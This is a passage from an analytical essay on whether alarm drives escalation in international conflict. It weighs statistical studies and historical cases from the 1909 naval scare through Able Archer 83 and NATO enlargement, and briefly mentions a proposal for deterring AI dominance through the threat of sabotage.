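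If that asymmetry means that one side does not react to the other, there is no loop. In Richardson's model, the product of the two sides' reactions would be zero, and any outburst would die away. But the same pattern would appear if that side reacted and deliberately varied the timing of its attacks, or if it could attack only when it had the means.

Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher, in *Both Sides Retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (2010), used a larger data set and included attacks that killed nobody. They found that Palestinian groups fired more rockets after Israel killed Palestinians. The probability that Palestinians would kill any Israelis also rose, though the number killed did not. The apparent asymmetry therefore came partly from counting only deaths. Each side probably responds to the other's violence to some extent, but they use different weapons and act on different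 scales, so researchers who count only one kind of violence may miss the feedback in one direction.

Retaliation is also an imperfect measure of alarm, because governments and armed groups may strike back to punish, to destroy an enemy's weapons or to satisfy their own supporters. Death counts can't distinguish these motives from fear of the next attack.

### Do hawks gain from fear?

Voting data provide better evidence on the second link, that alarm brings an advantage. Berrebi and Klor, in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (2008), compared Israeli localities that suffered terrorist attacks at different times. An attack in a locality within three months of an election raised the right-wing bloc's share of the two-bloc vote there by 1.35 percentage points. The shift was small, but it could affect who governed because the two blocs were nearly equal and attacks were common.

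The effect didn't always favour hawks. In left-leaning localities, deaths nearby moved votes to the right, while deaths elsewhere in the country moved them to the left. Fear of the same enemy seems to have pushed some voters towards force when the danger was close and others towards compromise when it was farther away.

Attacks frighten people, but they also kill neighbours and make survivors angry. *Terrorism and Voting* (Getmansky and Zeitzoff, 2014) came closer to isolating the effect of the threat by comparing Israeli localities within and outside the range of rockets from Gaza as that range increased. The right-wing vote was 2 to 6 percentage points higher in localities within range.

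Jaeger, Klor and colleagues, in *The Struggle for Palestinian Hearts and Minds* (2012), linked opinion polls to records of deaths and found that Israeli violence also increased Palestinian support for more radical factions, but that the increase disappeared within 90 days. Together these results suggest something like a loop in which each side's attacks help the other side's hardliners, though at least the effect on Palestinian opinion fades quickly without new violence.

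Politicians who promise a hard line gain here, even if they are no more afraid than their opponents, and the frightened voters may end up no safer. Voters may also have sensible reasons to prefer a hawkish government when attacks increase, if they think it will prevent further attacks. The evidence supports a modest version of the second link inside a democracy, but it doesn't bear on whether a frightened state gets more from its allies or rivals than a calm one does.

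### Hostile radio and lasting distrust

*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) tests whether hostile messages that cross a border provoke hostility in return. It compares Croatian villages near the Serbian border about a decade after the war of the 1990s. Serbian public radio reached some of these villages but not others, partly because of the terrain. Many Croats listened when they could get a signal, mostly for the non-political programmes. The villages with reception gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalist parties and had more graffiti insulting Serbs. In a laboratory experiment, Croats who heard the radio also became more hostile to Serbs.

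The broadcasts were for listeners in Serbia, but like MacDonald's ships, they affected the neighbours whether or not anyone intended it. This is better evidence for the third link than student players' reactions to a news clip, because the radio was part of ordinary life and the votes were real. However, the study found a rise in hostility, which can come from insult without any fear. The researchers didn't measure how likely the villagers thought a Serbian attack was.

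For a loop to keep going, suspicion has to outlast the event that caused it. Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti tested this in Uganda in *Seeds of Distrust* (2013). They compared surveys from 2000 and 2008, before and after an outbreak of ethnic fighting between 2002 and 2005, and matched the answers to records of where the fighting took place and which groups it involved. People more exposed to the fighting trusted others much less and identified much more strongly with their own ethnic group. This fits the same economists' war-trap model, in which fighting creates lasting suspicion that makes more fighting likely.

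*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies from more than 40 countries and found that people exposed to wartime violence tend to cooperate more in their local communities. This is compatible with the distrust found in the Ugandan surveys if people come to rely more on their own group and less on everyone else. The review found some signs of this shift, which would do little to reassure a rival group. The Ugandan surveys also show only that fighting led to distrust, not that the distrust then caused new fighting.

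### Measuring alarm and escalation

Two parts of the claim have no direct statistical test. The first is the highest-alarm rule. No data set examined here records how likely each member of an alliance thought an attack was before they chose a joint response, so nobody can use these data to check whether the response followed the highest estimate, the average or the strongest member's view. The second is the idea that rewarding alarm leads others to imitate it. Testing this would require evidence that governments express more alarm after seeing another government gain from doing so. Arms budgets and death counts can't be used to test either part.

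Even escalation, which seems easier to observe, is hard to define. Researchers often decide in advance that mobilising troops is escalatory and holding talks is not, but a threat that ends a crisis quickly has arguably de-escalated it. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) tried to classify actions by what followed them. They listed, sentence by sentence, the actions in written histories of 475 international crises. They counted an action as escalatory if more of the history tended to follow it, and as de-escalatory if the history tended to end soon after.

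Human experts had coded 9,358 events from these histories. A large language model applied the same categories, and the researchers kept any detail that two experts, or one expert and the model, had reported, which raised the total to 15,487. The researchers pooled the two sources without testing whether each would have led to the same conclusions, so the result depends on the model having read the histories much as an expert would.

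Although the researchers had classed new military alliances as cooperative, these were the strongest sign that a crisis would go on. Ultimatums and broken-off negotiations also tended to come before long stretches of crisis. Battles, retreats and surrenders tended to come near the end, perhaps because they show both sides who is likely to win. But by this measure, an invasion that defeats a country in a week counts as de-escalatory. The method also misses wars that resume years later, because the histories treat the renewed fighting as a separate crisis.

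Douglass and his co-authors found little support for the classic form of either of Jervis's models. States did not generally back down because an opponent had escalated, as the deterrence model predicts, and not every hostile act prolonged a crisis, as a simple spiral model predicts. More often, each side escalated when the other did and eased off when the other eased off. This resembles strategic complements, though two governments responding to the same events may also move together without reacting to each other.

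## Historical cases

Diaries, minutes and intelligence reports sometimes record what officials feared, so a single case can show whose alarm determined a policy, whether that alarm was accurate and how others responded.

### The naval race and July 1914

At the start of 1909, British admirals believed Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships that had made older ones obsolete, ahead of its published timetable. Britain expected to have 18 by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, had assumed Germany would have 13 by then, but now feared it would have 17, and possibly 21.

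The alarm was partly accurate. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, traces the reports to several independent sources. In March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted that he had promised two contracts months early and said he had done so to get a better price. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships started early would be finished early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship, partly because one group of firms made almost all the armour plate and delivered it late. In spring 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, fewer than the Admiralty had expected before the scare.

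The most alarmed people won the argument anyway. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill led the ministers who doubted the threat and opposed a big building programme. The Sea Lords, the admirals on the navy's governing board, made it known that they would resign together if the cabinet ignored them. Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, sided with them, although the prime minister had chosen him to restrain naval spending. Britain ordered two dreadnoughts under the 1908 budget and eight under the next. This was the highest-alarm rule operating inside one government.

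The British Admiralty's fear was probably sincere, but it consistently chose the worst reading of the news from Germany. Some historians suspect that the admirals exaggerated to get money. Seligmann finds this unlikely, because confidential navy reports still treated the early German contracts as fact in 1913, long after the scare. The Admiralty also distrusted one informant, the manager of an arms firm, because he stood to profit, and looked for confirmation elsewhere. John Fisher, the most senior admiral, wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying", and German denials didn't help, since Tirpitz had already done something he had always denied doing.

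Germany could not keep up with British shipbuilding. According to the historian Dirk Bönker's encyclopedia article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), British building decided the race almost as soon as it began. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany's 1908 law had provided for four new ships a year, but Germany planned only two for 1914. Acting on the highest alarm gave Britain the lead it wanted, but it also added to the suspicion on both sides, including a German fear of a sudden British attack. Even so, the building slowed down, as it does in Richardson's stable races.

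Churchill, who had opposed the 1909 programme, took charge of the navy in 1911 and tried to end the competition with a public offer. In March 1912 he told Parliament that Britain would start two ships for every one that Germany added to its plans, but would skip five if Germany skipped the three it had planned for 1913. He repeated the idea of a "naval holiday" twice in 1913. In the last version, Britain would skip four ships if Germany skipped two, which he said would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million. Neither government would have to negotiate or sign anything.

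Kaiser Wilhelm II answered that such a pause was possible only between allies. Maurer (2014), in a journal devoted to Churchill, explains that Tirpitz feared the offer would help German politicians who wanted a smaller navy. German leaders also wanted a political understanding with Britain before they would limit their ships. Many British officials disliked the idea too. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office thought it dangerous to negotiate with "so unscrupulous an adversary". In spring 1914 Churchill hoped to visit the German port of Kiel to discuss the holiday, mutual inspections and spreading out the two fleets to make a surprise attack harder. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, stopped him.

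Historians disagree about whether Churchill sincerely wanted the pause in warship building, or "naval holiday", that he offered Germany in 1912. Maurer thinks he did, but adds that a German refusal would help him persuade his own Liberal party to pay for warships. 1914-1918-online dismisses the later holiday talk as propaganda. Baliga and Sjöström call the 1912 offer sincere and say that Germany's hawkish response triggered an arms race, but the race had begun years earlier. The refusal is also weak evidence of German motives, because a pause would have preserved the larger British fleet's lead, and a frightened navy might have refused it as readily as an ambitious one.

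The crisis of July 1914 came closer to the example of States A, B and C. After a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Vienna feared that Serbian nationalism would break up its empire. Germany promised to support whatever action Vienna took, in effect letting the more alarmed ally decide. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia mobilised to support Serbia, and within a week most of Europe's great powers were at war. Vienna's alarm had some basis, since Serbian officers had helped the assassins, but the war destroyed the empire within about four years. On 2 August the Harvard historian Albert Bushnell Hart published an article headlined "Austrian Fear of Serb Empire is Real War Cause". Williamson (2014) notes that, within weeks, people in the countries fighting Germany had put the full blame on Berlin instead. That view has begun to weaken only recently,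 as research has found that Austria-Hungary was more desperate, and the alliance between France and Russia more aggressive, than previously thought.

Whether Germany was afraid matters more for theory. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, thought a two-front war was inevitable. On 29 July he sent the chancellor a memorandum, reprinted as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914), which pressed for early mobilisation against Russia. Like many German officers, he believed Germany's position had been weakening for years. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues, however, that German leaders knew the war would probably be long and started it to dominate Europe, not out of fear that their enemies would move first. Bönker takes a middle position. He thinks the naval race didn't cause the decision for war, but that losing it fed a panic among German elites about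 their country's place as a world power, and that Germany would not have taken such risks without that panic. This was a fear of losing status, which a greedy state can feel as strongly as a security seeker.

### Germany in the 1930s

The 1930s are the standard warning against taking a rival's complaints at face value. The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany with a small army, no air force and no submarines, and many people in Britain had come to think the treaty was unfair. Hitler presented rearmament as equal treatment for a country surrounded by armed neighbours. It was the French government that was really frightened. In Britain, the best-known alarmist was Churchill, who was out of office.

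Tirpitz had aimed for a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, so the naval agreement of June 1935, which held Germany to 35%, must have looked favorable to British officials. According to Baliga and Sjöström, they knew that Hitler's military strength was hard to judge but thought trusting him was worth the risk. They signed without consulting France. Two months earlier, Britain, France and Italy had jointly condemned German rearmament, and the naval agreement undermined that common front.

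Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in 1938. At Munich that September, Britain and France accepted his claim to the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. He occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939 and renounced the Anglo-German naval agreement the following month. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted that the other powers had let Germany "slip through the risky zone" while it was still weak.

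Hitler made his gains by pretending to have limited grievances, so this case supports only the second link of the claim, that stated insecurity can bring rewards. But the most alarmed people were right about him, and following their judgement earlier would probably have been safer. Churchill, who was one of them, sometimes overestimated the German air force, partly because Hitler overstated its strength. In March 1935 Hitler falsely told British ministers that it had already caught up with Britain's. Maurer remarks that the establishment that mocked Churchill's calls for rearmament in the 1930s had also led the criticism of his earlier, conciliatory proposal for a naval holiday. In hindsight, Churchill looks better than his critics on both.

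Historians still argue about whether British leaders misjudged Hitler or were mainly buying time. By 1940 Britain had better fighters and a working radar network, which it had lacked at the time of Munich. But Germany also used the time, and it gained the Czech arms factories. In terms of Powell's appeasement model, the argument is partly about which side was growing stronger faster, which is as hard to settle as what Hitler wanted.

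### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. That November, a panel of experts warned President Dwight Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American politicians and journalists began to talk about a "missile gap".

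The missile gap favored the United States. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to prepare for launch, so Khrushchev had built very few. American estimates of the Soviet missile force fell sharply once satellites had photographed more of the country.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 by the early 1960s |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
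| Actual number in 1961 | about 4 launchers |

Eisenhower doubted there was a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour because secret flights over the country had found no sign of large deployments, but he couldn't say so without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy attacked Eisenhower's administration over the gap and narrowly won the 1960 election. It isn't clear how many votes the issue moved, or how far Kennedy believed in the gap himself. Soon after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in private that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In June 1961 the armed services disagreed about the number of Soviet launchers, and their views matched their interests. The air force, which would get most of the new missiles, thought the estimate was too low, while the army and navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few launchers.

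The United States kept building after the alarm had proved false. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Eisenhower had started both programmes, but Kennedy enlarged and accelerated them. In October 1961 a senior defence official announced that, even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. This exposed Khrushchev's bluff. The following year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. Many historians think he did this partly to narrow the real gap cheaply, though he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

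After the Cuban crisis, the Soviet Union built missiles quickly, and by the early 1970s it had about 1,500 ICBMs, compared with 1,054 in the United States. McNamara admitted in a 1967 speech that the United States had bought more missiles than it needed because it couldn't be sure what Moscow would build, and that the Soviet buildup was partly a reaction to the American one.

Of the five cases, this one comes closest to the whole loop. The alarm was wrong, it benefited the people who voiced it, and the Soviet Union armed in response. But Khrushchev was partly to blame, because his boasts made the Americans react to missiles he didn't have. The Soviet army and arms industry also had their own reasons to build, and would probably have wanted more than a handful of ICBMs whatever Kennedy did. The race in launchers eventually levelled off, and in 1972 the two governments agreed to stop adding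 launchers.

### The war scare of 1983

In autumn 1983, the United States was about to deploy nuclear missiles in West Germany that could reach the Soviet Union in minutes. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and American troops had invaded Grenada after a communist coup. From 7 to 11 November, NATO headquarters rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some writers say Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first, which would mean that an unfounded fear nearly caused a nuclear war.

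Most of the evidence for a Soviet war scare during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He described mounting paranoia at KGB headquarters and linked it to RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme to detect signs of a coming nuclear attack. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles tested the story against archives in former Warsaw Pact countries. He found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that its list of 292 indicators wasn't final until 1986. East German and Czechoslovak officers had followed similar exercises in earlier years and described this one calmly. The Politburo, which would have had to approve a first strike, discussed only domestic matters at its next meeting. Weeks before the exercise, on 26 September, Soviet satellites had wrongly reported a mass launch of American missiles. The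 officer on duty dismissed the alarm, and the general staff in Moscow accepted this at once, which would be odd if it had been expecting an attack.

Other evidence supports a more limited scare. An *Editorial Note* in the US State Department's official history reproduces a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. He reported that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert on 2 November. If every regiment followed the order, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes. A later intercept described another Soviet air army preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness but says there was no general alert. He adds that missile crews were told the higher readiness was because of a Soviet national holiday.

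In 1990 a board that advised the president on intelligence concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute that obtains secret government records, treats this finding as proof that the scare was real. The institute has also published a speech by Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB before he led the Soviet Union, and argues from this and other Soviet papers that senior officials feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. Some officers may have been badly frightened while the leaders who controlled the weapons never considered using them. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, a specialist on the Soviet Union on the White House staff, judged that the Soviet leadership was not very worried about an immediate war but was very worried about the balance of power five to ten years ahead.

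The American response may have mattered as much as Soviet fear. Perroots told his commander that there wasn't enough evidence to raise the real alert level of American forces, and it was not raised. If the Americans had responded with their own alert, it would have seemed to confirm the suspicions of anyone in Moscow who suspected an attack. Perroots advised against an alert without the later report about nuclear weapons, and said afterwards that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known everything.

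The missiles arrived on schedule despite Soviet alarm, but the alarm may have softened President Ronald Reagan's tone. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government should tell them nobody intended to attack. He gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984. That June he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" and that he wanted to explore this with them face to face (National Security Archive, 2013). His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, denied in 1988 that Soviet fear had caused the change, saying Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second. By McFarlane's account, Reagan thought the Soviets were either irrationally afraid or faking it to intimidate him, and that he should ignore them in both cases.

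The CIA mostly believed the second possibility, that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" to block the missiles. Its director, William Casey, was less sure. He pointed out in June 1984 that bluster shouldn't require expensive steps, yet the Soviet armed forces had taken some, such as withdrawing their usual help with the harvest. This is the reasoning behind costly signals, although an expensive military step can show either fear or preparation for aggression. The analysts who had written the main estimate advised him the next day to play down his warning.

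If Soviet fear did influence Reagan, the case is evidence against the claim that rewarding alarm worsens competition. The reward was reassurance and talks, while the American military buildup continued. Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in 1985, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy the kind of missiles that had caused the dispute.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which states deter one another from seeking dominance in artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage any project they see as a bid for it. Critics object that rivals can't observe these projects well enough to know when one has become dangerous. Unlike a nuclear launch, a research advance may leave no outward sign, so the most suspicious government would tend to act first. Defenders can answer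 that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that agreed limits and better monitoring would make mistakes less likely.

### NATO enlargement and Russia

After the Cold War, Poland and other countries that had been under Soviet control asked to join NATO because they feared a future Russia. The alliance admitted three of them in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004, including the three Baltic states. In 2008 it declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members but set no date. Russia went to war with Georgia that year, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

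Foreign Policy's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* argues that Western governments should have expected NATO enlargement to cause trouble. NATO may be sincere when it says it is purely defensive, but Russia had no reason to take this on trust, and Russians can hold real fears that NATO officials regard as myths. The best evidence for this view is that Russian leaders objected to enlargement in the 1990s, long before Vladimir Putin had any plans for Ukraine. Without thinking the invasion was justified, supporters of this view can hold that the promise of future membership gave Russia a reason to act before Ukraine joined, while leaving Ukraine unprotected.

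Chatham House takes the opposing view that meeting Russia's demands would have endangered its neighbours. In December 2021, Russia demanded that NATO end its enlargement and withdraw forces it had stationed in eastern member states since 1997. Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine at the time, so giving in would have rewarded a threat. Putin had also published an essay that summer claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests an aim that no security guarantee could satisfy. When Finland, which has a long border with Russia, applied to join NATO in 2022, Putin said that its membership posed no direct threat, though he warned against putting military infrastructure there. That is hard to reconcile with a simple fear of NATO on Russia's border, but Russian leaders have long cared more about Ukraine than about Finland.

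It is unclear whom the highest-alarm rule would favor here, because parties on both sides of the border were frightened. Poland and the Baltic states got the protection they sought, and Russia grew more alarmed. If NATO had deferred to Russia instead, the countries in between would have been more exposed. The invasion hasn't settled which fear was more accurate. The Baltic governments saw it as proof that they had been right to seek protection, while critics of enlargement saw it as proof that they had been right about the danger of provoking Russia.

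Peace talks over Ukraine have raised the question of how much to concede to Russia. In November 2025 an American draft plan proposed that Ukraine write into its constitution that it would not join NATO and that NATO rule out admitting it. The following month Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said his country could give up its bid for membership in return for binding Western security guarantees. This arrangement might calm Russia if it acted out of fear, but if Russia is greedy, the guarantees alone would have to deter another attack.

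### Choosing cases and proving fear

These cases are famous for how they ended or how people think they nearly ended. Few historians write about an anxious ally that received the missiles it wanted and then calmed down. Suppose governments defer to the most alarmed party 100 times and war follows in five of those cases. If historians study all five wars and five of the 95 peaceful cases, half of the cases they study will have ended in war, though the true rate is one in twenty.

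According to *The New History of World War I*, the security dilemma and the spiral model were largely inspired by that war, and researchers then often tested explanations based on them against evidence from the same war. A theory will usually fit the case that suggested it, so 1914 can provide little independent support for either one, and even less if Lieber is right that German leaders were not driven by fear of a first strike.

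Sincere fear is also hard to prove. Seligmann's best evidence is a private letter from one admiral to another, because its author had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Fisher's letters are much weaker evidence, since he changed his arguments whenever it suited him. In the Able Archer debate, former Soviet officials may have wanted to look calm in hindsight, and Gordievsky had an interest in his information seeming important. Governments can also remove evidence from the public record. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) reported that the State Department had deleted records about the exercise from its official history after publishing them.

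Proof of imitation is even rarer. The closest case is McFarlane's account that Reagan suspected the Soviets of faking their fear to gain an advantage. None of these histories quotes an official who decided to show more alarm after seeing another government benefit from doing so.
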